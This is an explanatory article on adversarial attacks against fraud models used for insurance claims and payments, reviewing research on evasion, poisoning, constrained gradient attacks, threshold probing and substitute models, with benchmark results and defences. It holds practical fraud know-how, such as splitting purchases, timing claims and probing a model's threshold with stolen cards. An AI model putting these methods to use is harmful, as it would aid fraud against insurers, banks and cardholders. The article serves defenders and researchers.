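# Detecting adversarial attacks on AI used for insurance claims and financial transactions: costs, benefits and limits

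## What counts as an adversarial attack on a claims or payments model?

Insurers, banks and payment firms use machine learning to help decide whether to pay a claim or let a transaction through, sometimes before anyone looks at the case. These systems rely on a fraud model, which scores how likely each claim or transaction is to be fraudulent. Money depends on that score, so some people try to manipulate it. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a model err in the attacker's favour by shaping its inputs or its training data.

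*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces early research on these attacks to a 1988 paper and to 2004 work on getting junk mail past simple filters. The field grew large only after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute misleading inputs for neural networks and simpler models. Much of the later research used photographs, and some of its vocabulary doesn't fit bank transfers well.

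In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks about their use of AI. Ten of them used it to detect fraud. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which collects the banks' own accounts, the banks use these models to find fraudulent transactions, account takeover, identity fraud and loan fraud. The models run in real time and alert human investigators. A typical technique is gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. None of the banks used generative AI to detect fraud. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, warn against generalising from such a small sample.

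Insurers often use generative AI earlier in the process, to turn documents into data. The European insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using it, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. Back-end tools, such as software that extracts data from invoices and medical reports, made up 64% of the reported uses. In Britain, 86% of the 196 financial firms that answered an official survey published in October 2026 use AI. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that most of the AI agents in use recommend actions and leave the decision to people. Fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

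### From submission to decision

Suppose a thief has someone else's card details and tries to buy a €900 laptop online. The thief enters the card number and a delivery address, and chooses the device and the time of purchase. Most fields in the resulting record are mutable features, meaning the attacker can change them.

The firm then turns the record into features, the values that the model takes as input. Some are raw fields, such as the amount. Others summarise many transactions, such as the card's average spend over the past month or the number of payments in the last hour. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023), written with the payment processor Worldline, points out that these aggregated features depend on the account's past use, which limits what an attacker can do. The thief cannot change the cardholder's past transactions, though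 a few small purchases beforehand might shift an average slightly.

The model uses the features to compute a score, perhaps 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold, the firm blocks the case or sends it to a person for review. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes how an anti-fraud department uses rules in addition to the score, which investigators write to catch schemes like those they have already found. The combined system may approve or block the purchase, ask for more verification, or open an investigation. The thief takes no part in this step but learns from it, because an approval or a refusal is a clue to where the threshold lies.

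The firm later labels the purchase as fraudulent or honest and adds the label to the training data for the next version of the model. Labels come from investigators or from outside, for instance when a card issuer reports a fraud. Tax and colleagues note that when the system blocks a purchase automatically, no outside report follows, so the firm may never find out whether the purchase was fraudulent. Outsiders also have some influence over the labels, because a fraud that nobody reports can enter the training data as an honest purchase.

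A motor claim can pass through the same stages, but with more of the evidence under the claimant's control. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a driver reports a dented door through an insurer's app and uploads a description, four photographs and a garage's repair estimate. The driver controls the description and photographs, while the garage, which may be honest or may share in the proceeds, controls the estimate. The insurer has little independent information beyond the policy's start date, the driver's past claims and any other records it can consult.

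Software extracts the amounts from the estimate, and an image model grades the damage. The fraud model then scores features derived from these results, such as the number of days between the start of the policy and the accident, or the size of the bill relative to the visible dent. If the score is below the threshold and the sum is modest, the insurer pays without human review, which is called straight-through processing. Otherwise the claim goes to a handler, who may refuse it or send someone to look at the car. Because the image model's output feeds into the fraud model, an attacker who can change the damage grade may not need to know anything about the fraud model.

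The insurer also gets worse feedback than the card firm. Cardholders complain about charges they do not recognise, but an insurer that has paid a padded repair bill gets no such complaint.

### Evasion, poisoning and the attacker's knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by when they happen. Evasion changes the input to a model already in use, as when the thief splits the €900 purchase into smaller ones or the driver edits a photograph. Poisoning corrupts the data the firm uses to train or retrain the model, so the model is already flawed when the attacker submits the real case.

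When an attacker alters a card payment record, the result has to be feasible, meaning that it still satisfies the rules a real transaction must obey (Lunghi and colleagues give the example that an amount cannot be negative), and it has to bring in money. These conditions matter more than the usual one in image research, where an evasive input has to look almost identical to the original so that a person notices nothing. That resemblance matters little for a card payment because no one compares the thief's record with an innocent version of it.

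The NIST taxonomy also lists what an attacker may control or have access to: the inputs at the time of use, the training data, the labels on that data, the model's parameters, its source code, and queries to the model. An outside fraudster can control inputs and has some form of query access. Changing parameters or source code would take an insider or a compromised supplier.

Attacks on training data are harder to judge. Lunghi and colleagues consider poisoning very difficult in card fraud, because the training set is generally not available online and even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough transactions to matter among the huge number that firms process daily. Singh and colleagues report that none of the banks in the ECB workshops lets a model keep learning on its own after deployment, so a corrupted record has no effect until the bank next retrains the model.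 Volume would protect an insurer less if it trained on only a few thousand claims of a given type.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its design and training data. Few real fraudsters know this much, and researchers assume it mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals and often works by submitting cases and watching the results. Vassilev and colleagues call the range in between gray-box. They single out finance as a field where it is important to consider gray-box attackers who know which features the firm computes, as a former employee might well.

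Some black-box attackers can see the model's score, while others see only the final decision. A card thief normally sees only the decision, and each test may use up a card. An adaptive attacker knows or learns of the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Such attackers are the hardest to defend against, and Vassilev and colleagues say defences need to be tested against them.

Most of these attacks aim to get a bad case accepted. Lunghi and colleagues mention that an attacker could instead trigger so many false alarms that the checking system can no longer function.

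### Lies, forgeries and tuned inputs

A model can be wrong about a fraudulent claim without anyone having attacked it. For example, a driver may exaggerate their injuries after a real collision. *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (Amerirad, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2023) uses this as its example of soft fraud, which is unplanned and more common than planned fraud. If a model accepts the exaggeration, a claims handler with the same file would probably accept it too. The lie does not depend on a model being involved, so it makes more sense to treat it as fraud against the insurer than as an attack on the model.

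Forging evidence takes planning, and Amerirad and colleagues class falsified accident documents as hard fraud. In health insurance, they describe people pasting part of one medical scan into another, or copying one part of an image to elsewhere in the same image to hide or add something. A forger wants the forgery to pass whatever check the insurer uses, and a good enough one will get past an expert as well as a program.

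An input tuned to one model's weaknesses is different because it need not deceive a person. A demonstration in the same paper used the 116 images in a public mammogram collection that show an abnormality, 64 benign and 52 malignant. In this scenario, the attacker alters a benign image so that the insurer's classifier labels it malignant and the claim appears to deserve a larger payment. If the attack works as intended, a doctor looking at the altered image still sees a benign growth.

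Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. Vassilev and colleagues describe more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks of ID.me, a face recognition service, in the second half of 2020, and count them as evasion. People wore masks, or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else, to claim unemployment benefits, so they also used forged evidence to deceive a machine. A mask would probably fail at a staffed counter, but the fake driving licence and wig that US prosecutors say one man used in a $2.5 million scheme might have worked there too.

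A false claim can also be tailored to a model. For example, a driver might buy cover for a car that already has a dent, hear that claims in the first weeks of a policy get high scores, and wait three months before reporting the dent as new. The photograph is genuine, and the delay might also fool a human handler who is suspicious of early claims. But the driver chose the date to lower the score, so this is an adversarial attack under the definition above, and it requires no technical skill.

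Some evidence suggests that real attackers prefer methods of this sort. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. The sample excluded pages that the detector had confidently passed as safe, so the study cannot rule out more refined attacks that succeeded completely. It does suggest that a firm that prepares only for mathematically optimised inputs will miss many attacks.

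The distinction matters most when a firm chooses a remedy. Sending more cases to human reviewers should help against a mask or a tuned scan, because a person may immediately see what the model missed. It helps against an exaggerated injury only if the reviewer can find information that is not in the file.

### Three detection tasks

Firms and researchers use the word "detection" for three jobs. The first is fraud detection, which means determining whether a claim is false or a payment unauthorised. The second is determining whether someone has altered a photograph, a document or a record to mislead the model. A component that detects such manipulated inputs is an attack detector. The third is noticing a campaign, in which someone tests or steers the model across many submissions.

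Doing one of these jobs well does not mean doing the others well. If a claimant crops a photograph to hide a neighbour's number plate, an attack detector may correctly flag the edit even though the claim is honest. Another claimant may submit an unedited photograph of damage from an accident that another insurer has already paid for. The attack detector has no manipulation to find, but the fraud model may well catch the claim from its history.

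Attack campaigns are easiest to miss when the fraud model appears to be working well. Lunghi and colleagues describe a brute-force approach in which a fraudster compromises multiple cards and makes many transactions to learn which kinds the model accepts as genuine. The firm may block card after card and count each block as a success. Meanwhile, the fraudster learns where the model's threshold lies, then commits the expensive fraud on a card held back for that purpose.

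A firm has to look at cases together to catch this. Tax and colleagues recommend grouping related cases, such as those from the same internet address, into one investigation, which saves time and gives the investigator context. They also distinguish adversarial drift, where fraudsters change their behaviour in response to the firm's actions, from natural drift, where honest customers change theirs. A sudden run of unusual purchases might be either, and a campaign detector that cannot tell them apart will raise false alarms every holiday season, when honest customers shop differently.

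### Measuring a detector

An invented example is enough to define the usual measures. A firm scores 10,000 card payments, 100 of them fraudulent, and flags every payment that scores above its threshold.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of honest payments that the firm flags, which is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, which is 80 out of 278, or about 29%. Precision is low despite the low false positive rate because honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1. Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the firm flags, which is 80 out of 100, or 80%.

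At 29% precision, an investigator who opens every flagged case finds an honest customer about seven times in ten. Tax and colleagues stress that investigators have limited time and that alerts must be precise or investigators will tire of them. A false positive that triggers an automatic block takes up no investigator's time, but it turns away a genuine customer.

All of these figures are for one threshold. If the firm raised it, the model might flag only 100 payments, 50 of them fraudulent, which would increase precision to 50% and cut the share of fraud caught to 50%. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against the share of fraud caught at every possible threshold. It equals 1 for a model that ranks every fraud above every honest payment, and on these data it would be about 0.01 for a model that scores at random, since 1% of the payments are fraudulent. The same measures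 work for an attack detector, with "manipulated" in place of "fraudulent".

But these figures describe only the cases the firm has counted, and an attacker can add new ones. Suppose fraudsters work out how to stay below the threshold and get 100 more fraudulent payments through. The flagged column does not change. Precision is still 29% and the false positive rate is still 2%, but the share of fraud caught has dropped from 80% to 40%. The firm will learn of the drop only when cardholders start to report the losses.

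## How can a claim or transaction record be altered to pass a fraud model?

To get a fraudulent record to score below the fraud threshold, an attacker has to choose which fields to change and by how much. Researchers had already solved this problem for photographs by working out how the model's output responds to each pixel, then shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the model err. Since about 2020, several groups have tried the same approach on loan applications, card payments and insurance claims, with success rates ranging from almost zero to 100%. Much of this variation comes from how strictly each group required that a real person could submit the altered record.

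### Why image methods do not carry over to records

An altered claim or transaction record has to obey rules that don't apply to an altered image. Each pixel can take any value from 0 to 255 regardless of its neighbours, so an image with slightly wrong pixels is still valid.

Some of the rules concern categories. A model needs numbers, so a firm usually turns a field such as card type into several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others (one-hot encoding). An attack designed for images changes these columns by small amounts, as it would pixel values, and may produce a card that is 70% Visa and 30% Mastercard. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) treats a record as invalid if a category column holds anything other than 0 or 1, or if a field doesn't have exactly one column set to 1.

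Arithmetic links other fields. On a fixed-rate loan, the monthly instalment follows from the amount borrowed $L$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $n$:

$$\text{instalment} = \frac{L\,r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n-1}$$

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attacker lowers the instalment to $320 and leaves the other fields unchanged, the record describes a loan that no lender could have issued, and a simple check would reject it before the model scored it.

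Attackers cannot change some of the fields in a record. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) lists repayment amounts, merchant categories, device data and self-reported income among the fields attackers can often change, and date of birth and account age among those they cannot.

Features that summarise past behaviour are the hardest for an attacker to manipulate. Suppose a bank's model uses the number of transfers in the past day, their average and their total. Three transfers averaging €300 must total €900, so an attack that lowers only the total produces an impossible combination. Even if the values are consistent, the attacker still has to find a transfer that would produce them when the bank adds it to the victim's real history.

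In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues tested attack methods developed for image models, assuming an insider who could insert ready-made model inputs directly into the bank's system. They computed the changes on a neural network, and two of the three methods fooled that network more than 98% of the time. Only 16.1% of the altered frauds also fooled a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) trained on the same data.

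Off-the-shelf attack software can also fail because it is written for models with a decision threshold of 0.5. Fraud is rare, so a fraud model often has a much lower threshold. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, attacked a model that scored German loan applications and had a threshold of 0.192. Three standard attacks failed every time because they stopped once the score fell below 0.5.

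Once the Sony researchers supplied the right threshold, all three attacks succeeded on every application. But up to 87% of the values the attacks produced were unrealistic, such as a yes/no field set to neither. The researchers then changed each value to a valid one and froze four fields, including the applicant's age, and the success rate stayed at 100%. In one case, a single change to the recorded status of the applicant's current account cut the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. A real applicant could make that change only if the lender didn't check the account's status.

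The Sony team also attacked an unnamed live system. They built a substitute model, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, and submitted them. The live system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and automatically accepted six. This success rate is far below 100%, but evidence from systems in commercial use is rare.

### Projected gradient descent, with and without repairs

The standard image method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It requires a model whose output changes smoothly with its input, such as a neural network, and an attacker who can compute that change. Starting from the original record $x$, the attack repeats this step:

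$$x^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{Proj}_{\epsilon}\!\left(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^{(t)},y)\big),\;x\right)$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the record after $t$ steps, $y$ is its true label and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The loss $J$ grows as the model's prediction moves away from the true label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ measures how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so every feature moves up or down by the same small amount $\alpha$. $\mathrm{Proj}_{\epsilon}$ then pulls back any feature that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. For a fraudulent record, a higher loss means a lower fraud score, so after enough steps the score may fall below the threshold. An older and cruder method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

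Nothing in this formula refers to card types or instalments. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, add two operations to each step:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{\mathcal G}\!\left(\mathrm{Proj}_{\epsilon}\big(x^{(t)}+m\odot\Delta^{(t)},\;x\big)\right)$$

$\Delta^{(t)}$ is the attack's proposed change. The mutability mask $m$ is 1 for features the attacker can change and 0 for the rest, so multiplying by it feature by feature ($\odot$) cancels any change to the rest. $\Pi_{\mathcal G}$ then repairs the record. It sets the largest column of a one-hot field to 1 and the others to 0, and it overwrites a loan's instalment with the value from the formula above.

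Suppose one step lowers the $10,000 loan to $9,900 and the instalment to $320. The repair keeps the new amount and sets the instalment to $328.82. The next step starts from a loan that could exist, so the attack doesn't use up steps on records that a simple check would reject.

### FraudBench

Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how much difference these operations make. It covers three public datasets of payments and one of loans from Lending Club, a US lender, where the model predicts default rather than fraud. The models are a small neural network, XGBoost (a widely used form of gradient boosting), and an ensemble that averages the probabilities from those two and a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features converted into a probability).

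The main experiment attacks the neural network with an adaptive variant of PGD, using ten steps and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1. The researchers standardised the numerical features, so each one can move by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. They ran the attack with no constraints, discarding the infeasible records afterwards. They also ran it with repairs after every step, and with both repairs and the mask. The last three columns of the table count the feasible records whose prediction changed, averaged over three runs.

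| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default | Filter afterwards | Repair each step | Repair and mask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| European card payments (anonymised) | 284,807 | 0.17% | 0.0 | – | – |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

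The anonymised card data has no meaningful rules to enforce, so the researchers used it as a control.

An unconstrained attack cut the network's PR-AUC from 0.433 to 0.075 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.626 to 0.005 on Sparkov, but none of the altered records that changed a prediction was feasible. Filtering out the infeasible records returned the PR-AUC on IEEE-CIS to 0.433. A firm that tested its model this way might conclude that the model was safe, but the test shows only that an unconstrained attack rarely produces a feasible record by chance.

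That conclusion could be very wrong for Lending Club, where filtering left 3.7 feasible changed predictions on average, while an attack with the repairs and the mask built in produced 2,832.3 with the same $\epsilon$.

The mask left the attacker fewer fields to change but increased the count, probably because the repair step enforced only the instalment formula. Without the mask, the attack could still break other rules, such as the rule that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts, and about 27% of its changed predictions came from infeasible records. Freezing the fields that borrowers do not control prevents many of these errors. With infeasible records included, the unmasked attack changed about 2,830 predictions, almost the same number as the masked attack.

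On IEEE-CIS, the mask cut the count from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to the overlap between the features that predict the outcome and the features an attacker can change. On Lending Club, borrowers supply their income and the loan's amount, purpose and term, and altering these fields was enough to change many predictions. On IEEE-CIS, much of the predictive information is in fields that the payment firm generates. A firm can roughly estimate this overlap for its own model before running any attack by checking who supplies the most important features.

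The effect of an attack depends on which fields the researchers let it change. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) also used Lending Club data, in a smaller set of 396,030 loans, and found milder effects. When applicants could alter only their income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving credit balance, share of revolving credit used, loan purpose and postcode, PGD lowered the ROC AUC of the three models from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.87. (ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid.) When the attack could change any field, PGD of the same strength lowered it to 0.74.

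Even the milder result could be expensive for a lender, because the share of defaults that the logistic regression caught fell from 76% to 65% under PGD. Another method, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that alters the decision. It cut the share of defaults caught by a transformer model from 76% to 51%.

The two teams disagree about what a borrower controls. Zeng and colleagues let the borrower choose the loan amount but not change credit-bureau records. Niewzwaag and colleagues fixed the loan amount but let the borrower change the revolving balance, which a lender would normally get from a credit bureau. Both teams set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, but the two values are not comparable. Zeng and colleagues measured it in standard deviations, and a tenth of one is about $6,200 of annual income in the smaller dataset. Niewzwaag and colleagues scaled each field by its full range, and incomes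 in their raw data go up to $8.7 million. They removed some outliers first, but their attacker could probably still misstate income by an amount that any lender would notice.

### Limits of the FraudBench results

FraudBench used three random seeds and a 10% subsample of each dataset, with a fifth of each subsample serving as the test set. The Lending Club test set therefore had about 26,800 loans, and the 2,832 changed predictions amount to roughly 11% of them. The test set for the anonymised card data had only about ten frauds, too few to conclude much about any model.

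The counts also include changes in either direction. A good loan that the model came to classify as a default counts as much as a default that it came to classify as good. No borrower would want the first change, so the number of successes useful to an attacker is probably lower than 2,832.

The Lending Club model was also weak before the attack. Its PR-AUC was 0.308, and random scoring would give about 0.20. The attack reduced its PR-AUC to 0.105, which means the model tended to rank defaulters as safer than good borrowers. A stronger model's rankings might have been harder to reverse.

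Zeng and colleagues describe their $\epsilon$ as a stress test rather than a model of what an attack costs. An applicant who understates a loan by $800 gives up $800, while one who overstates their income by a similar amount may give up nothing. A limit on the money an attacker gives up would treat these two changes differently.

The largest gap in FraudBench's results concerns tree models, which are common in fraud detection. Decision trees change their output in jumps and have no useful gradient, so PGD does not work on them. For XGBoost, FraudBench mainly used Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. On Lending Club, counting both feasible and infeasible changes, the attack changed about 290 of XGBoost's predictions, compared with about 2,800 for the neural network. On IEEE-CIS, however, XGBoost had the lowest PR-AUC of the three models under the unconstrained attack and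 the highest after filtering, so a firm comparing models on PR-AUC would choose differently depending on the test. FraudBench did not run Square Attack with the repairs or the mask, so it has no result for XGBoost on its own against an attacker who keeps to the rules while searching.

Measuring a model's accuracy on ordinary records cannot replace testing it under constrained attack. *TabularBench*, a broader benchmark of neural networks on tabular data, found that models with similar accuracy on ordinary records differed widely in their accuracy under such attacks.

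### Which defences helped

Zeng and colleagues also compared three defences. Adversarial training adds altered records to the training data with their correct labels. Z-score clipping resets any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the average to that limit before the model scores the record. The third defence replaces the neural network with the ensemble. The table gives the PR-AUC under attack, with the repairs and the mask in place for every dataset except the anonymised card payments.

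| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Z-score clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| European card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Clipping did not help on any dataset, which is unsurprising because the attack moves each value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, and clipping changes only values more than three standard deviations from the mean. Clipping may also have done harm by hiding extreme values that were signs of fraud.

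The ensemble did best on the card payments but very badly on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, where the undefended neural network held up far better. Averaging several models evidently does not guarantee that their weaknesses cancel out.

Adversarial training was the best option on all three datasets with rules. Its Lending Club score of 0.316 under attack is suspicious, because it is slightly higher than the undefended model's score with no attack. In a more extreme case, Niewzwaag and colleagues trained a neural network on FGSM examples, and its ROC AUC was 0.952 on records altered by FGSM but only 0.897 on unaltered ones. They explain that the attack shifts every record by a fixed amount, and the model learns to recognise the shift. Adversarial training may have had the same effect in FraudBench.

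A model that recognises one attack may do no better against another. When Niewzwaag and colleagues tested the same network on records with some fields pushed to their highest or lowest values, its ROC AUC was 0.852, about the same as the 0.855 without adversarial training. Training on a mixture of attacks gave more even protection, with a ROC AUC of 0.867 on those records and about 0.91 under FGSM and PGD. So a firm that trains and tests against the same attack will overestimate its protection.

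### Evasion with ordinary bank transfers

These experiments all alter finished records, but a thief can only order payments, and the bank computes the features from them. Carminati and colleagues designed their attack around this restriction, so every altered record in their main experiment corresponds to a transfer a customer could have made.

The researchers had two datasets from one banking group, covering 2012–13 and 2014–15 and together containing about a million transactions. The bank had removed the frauds, so the researchers worked with its experts to add artificial ones modelled on phishing and banking malware. In their scenario, the attacker has malware on the victim's device or has stolen their login details, has seen a month of the victim's transactions, and can order transfers. The attacker controls only the amount and time of each transfer. To choose them, the attacker trains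 a substitute fraud model on other bank data and submits only the transfers that the substitute would accept.

The researchers tested this attack against six fraud detection systems, each of which flagged the most suspicious 1% of transactions. An attacker who knew nothing about the bank's system got 60% to 63% of submitted transfers past a random forest, 80% to 89% past XGBoost and a neural network, and 98% to 100% past a logistic regression. The paper's summary gives a range of 60% to 100%, but the full results include a rate of 45% for a system that learns from analysts' feedback.

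Partial knowledge made little difference. Across three scenarios with different sums, the evasion rate against the neural network was 85%, 89% and 88% for an attacker with no knowledge, and 88%, 85% and 93% for one who knew which features the bank computed. Keeping the feature list secret may therefore give a bank little protection.

An attacker with full knowledge evaded every system 100% of the time, because they had an exact copy of the bank's model and held back any transfer it would flag. Against the random forest, they submitted only about a third of the planned transfers. In the scenario with the largest transfers, the attacker stole slightly less with full knowledge (€7.7 million from 320 victims) than with no knowledge (€8.1 million), but with full knowledge the bank never noticed.

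An attacker without full knowledge of the system ran a serious risk of detection. Most individual transfers got past the random forest, but it still detected the attack on 68% to 93% of victims when the attacker had no knowledge of the system. Carminati and colleagues consider this a strong deterrent, along with the difficulty of obtaining bank data to train the substitute model.

Some of the high evasion rates are also due more to a weak target than to the attack. The bank's own system, Banksealer, let through 75% to 95% of the transfers from the attacker with no knowledge, but it had caught only 11.5% of the artificial frauds without any evasion attempt. Under the same conditions, the logistic regression had caught 46% and the random forest 96%. Both datasets also came from the same bank, so the experiment cannot show how well a substitute trained on another bank's customers would work.

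### Attacks published in 2025

Planting malware on each victim's device takes far more effort than buying stolen card numbers. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes an attacker who holds stolen cards but cannot see their past transactions, and who learns only whether each payment goes through. The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different values, receives a reward when a payment passes, and gradually shifts towards the values that work.

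The researchers used simulated card payments, the anonymised European card data and a set of purely artificial points, each balanced so that half the records were fraudulent. The simulated payments are the most informative because their fields still have meanings. When the attacker had no control over features based on the history of the customer or the payment terminal, a random forest accepted 24% of the first 300 fraudulent payments and 28% of the first 4,000. The same model missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so the attack added little, and the attacker would have had up to 2,880 cards blocked. A neural network did much worse in the same setting, accepting 80% of the first 300 payments and 97% of the first 4,000.

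On the European card data, the attack success rate over 4,000 attempts ranged from 64% to 91% against the random forest and from 93% to 96% against the neural network. These rates are harder to interpret because the dataset's publishers replaced nearly all the original fields with 28 components, each a weighted mixture of the originals, to protect customers' privacy. Outsiders can't tell which components a thief could influence, so the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker controlled. Their only feasibility check was a rule that rejected payments with extreme values.

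*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same European data but gave the attacker full access to a logistic regression model. A single FGSM step cut the share of fraud the model caught from 92% to 56%. The paper's reported transfer rate of 94% comes from testing 36 altered frauds on a random forest trained on the same data, where 34 got through. Carminati and colleagues got 16.1% in a similar test, so the rate evidently varies a great deal with the data and the attack, and 36 records are too few for a reliable estimate.

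Probably none of these records could occur in practice. In the example Fok and colleagues published, the attack moved all 28 components by 2.2, taking one from −0.15 to −2.35, while the amount fell only from 19.73 to 17.53. A thief can choose an amount but cannot set a component directly, and the researchers did not check whether any real payment would produce the new values. The experiment does show that two very different models can make the same mistakes, which matters to a firm that relies on a second model to catch what the first one misses.

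The highest success rate is in medical insurance, where *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (Pang and Li, 2025) reports that 99% of generated claims passed as legitimate against both XGBoost and a neural network. The attacker sees the fraud model's outputs but not its internals or training data. They train a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into claim records, and reward it when the fraud model accepts a record.

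The dataset has only 1,000 claims. They appear to be motor claims, despite the paper's title, because the named features include incident severity and the size of the vehicle claim. Random noise, applied repeatedly until it worked, cut XGBoost's accuracy from 81% to 7%, so the 99% may be due as much to weak models as to the attack method.

Pang and Li do not describe any check that the generated records obey the rules of a real claim. Even a record that obeyed those rules would not correspond to any accident, because it starts as random numbers. To collect the money, a claimant would have to stage an accident that matched the record, or forge photographs and a repair bill to support it.

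## What can attackers gain by probing a model or corrupting its training data?

An attacker who sees only a fraud model's decisions can narrow down its threshold in a few attempts. Suppose a thief pays €400 with a stolen card and the payment goes through, then tries €800 on a similar card and the bank refuses. The threshold for that kind of purchase probably lies between the two amounts. Trying €600 next would halve the gap, and six such attempts in total would narrow it to about €6.

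In a real search, two cards may get different answers for the same purchase, because the score also depends on each card's history, which the thief can't see. Lunghi and colleagues point out that card thieves have no separate testing phase, because every test is also an attempted fraud. A dishonest claimant could likewise send in small claims to learn which ones an insurer pays without review, but each claim needs a policy and leaves a record.

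The value of this feedback depends on the model. Lunghi and colleagues also tried a simpler attack that imitates genuine payments and ignores the bank's answers. With no control over history features, it got only 33% of simulated payments past the neural network that FRAUD-RLA had beaten 97% of the time. Against a random forest, learning from the answers barely helped. But when the attacker could also control the features based on the payment terminal's history, as a dishonest merchant might, FRAUD-RLA's success rate against the random forest rose from 32% over the first 300 payments to 74% over 4,000.

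### Substitute models

An attacker can do much of this searching in private with a substitute model, for example one trained on the real model's answers. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied several types of model for tabular data using 100 to 1,000 queries per model. Part of their method takes two records that the model classifies differently, queries a record halfway between them, and repeats this on the half where the classification changes. Eight such steps shrink the gap to 1/256 of its original size. The copy of a random forest agreed with the original on 91% of new records in a crop dataset and 73% in a dataset of handwritten digits.

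Some services explain each prediction. Withholding part of the explanation didn't protect the model from this attack, because the attacker could estimate the useful part, a set of cut-off values for each feature, from a few records of their own. The explanation software takes these values from the quartiles of ordinary data.

Magara and colleagues assumed that the service returns probabilities and that the attacker knows the type of model. They used no fraud data. An attacker who sees only approvals and refusals would probably need many more queries to copy a fraud model. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) also notes that hundreds of queries may be enough for a simple model but that complex ones generally need many more.

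The other way is to train the substitute on similar data from elsewhere, as Carminati and colleagues did, though such data is hard to obtain. The quality of the substitute also matters. *AdvBench*, Biarese's master's thesis from 2022–23, found that attacks using a substitute's gradients stole far less than attacks using only its decisions, unless the attacker knew everything about the bank's system. Biarese attributes this to a less precise substitute in the gradient attacks. *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura's thesis from 2021–22, combined several models into one substitute. With partial knowledge of the target, this attack had a detection rate of 0% to 50%, compared with more than 58% for the attack it was based on. Ventura's attacker also controlled more fields, so the better substitute may not explain the whole improvement.

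### How a missed fraud becomes training data

A fraud that gets past the model can make the next one easier. If a bank retrains its model regularly, as Biarese notes, a successful evasion is also a poisoning:

1. A thief orders a transfer that resembles the victim's usual ones, and it scores below the threshold.
2. The bank pays it. Nobody disputes it, so the bank records it as legitimate.
3. The record enters the next training set as an example of an honest transfer.
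4. The retrained model gives similar transfers a lower score, and the thief tries a larger amount.

An invented example shows how this can add up. Suppose a bank uses a model to score transfers to new foreign accounts. Each transfer's score is the share of past transfers of this kind, within €500 of its amount, that the bank has recorded as fraud. The bank blocks any transfer that scores 20% or more. At first, a €900 transfer scores 15% and passes, while transfers of €1,300, €1,700 and €2,100 score too high. A thief who controls several victims' accounts starts with 12 transfers of €900.

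| Retraining | Missed frauds since the last one | Next amount | Its score before the frauds | Its score after retraining |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 12 of €900 | €1,300 | 22/100 = 22.0% | 22/112 = 19.6% |
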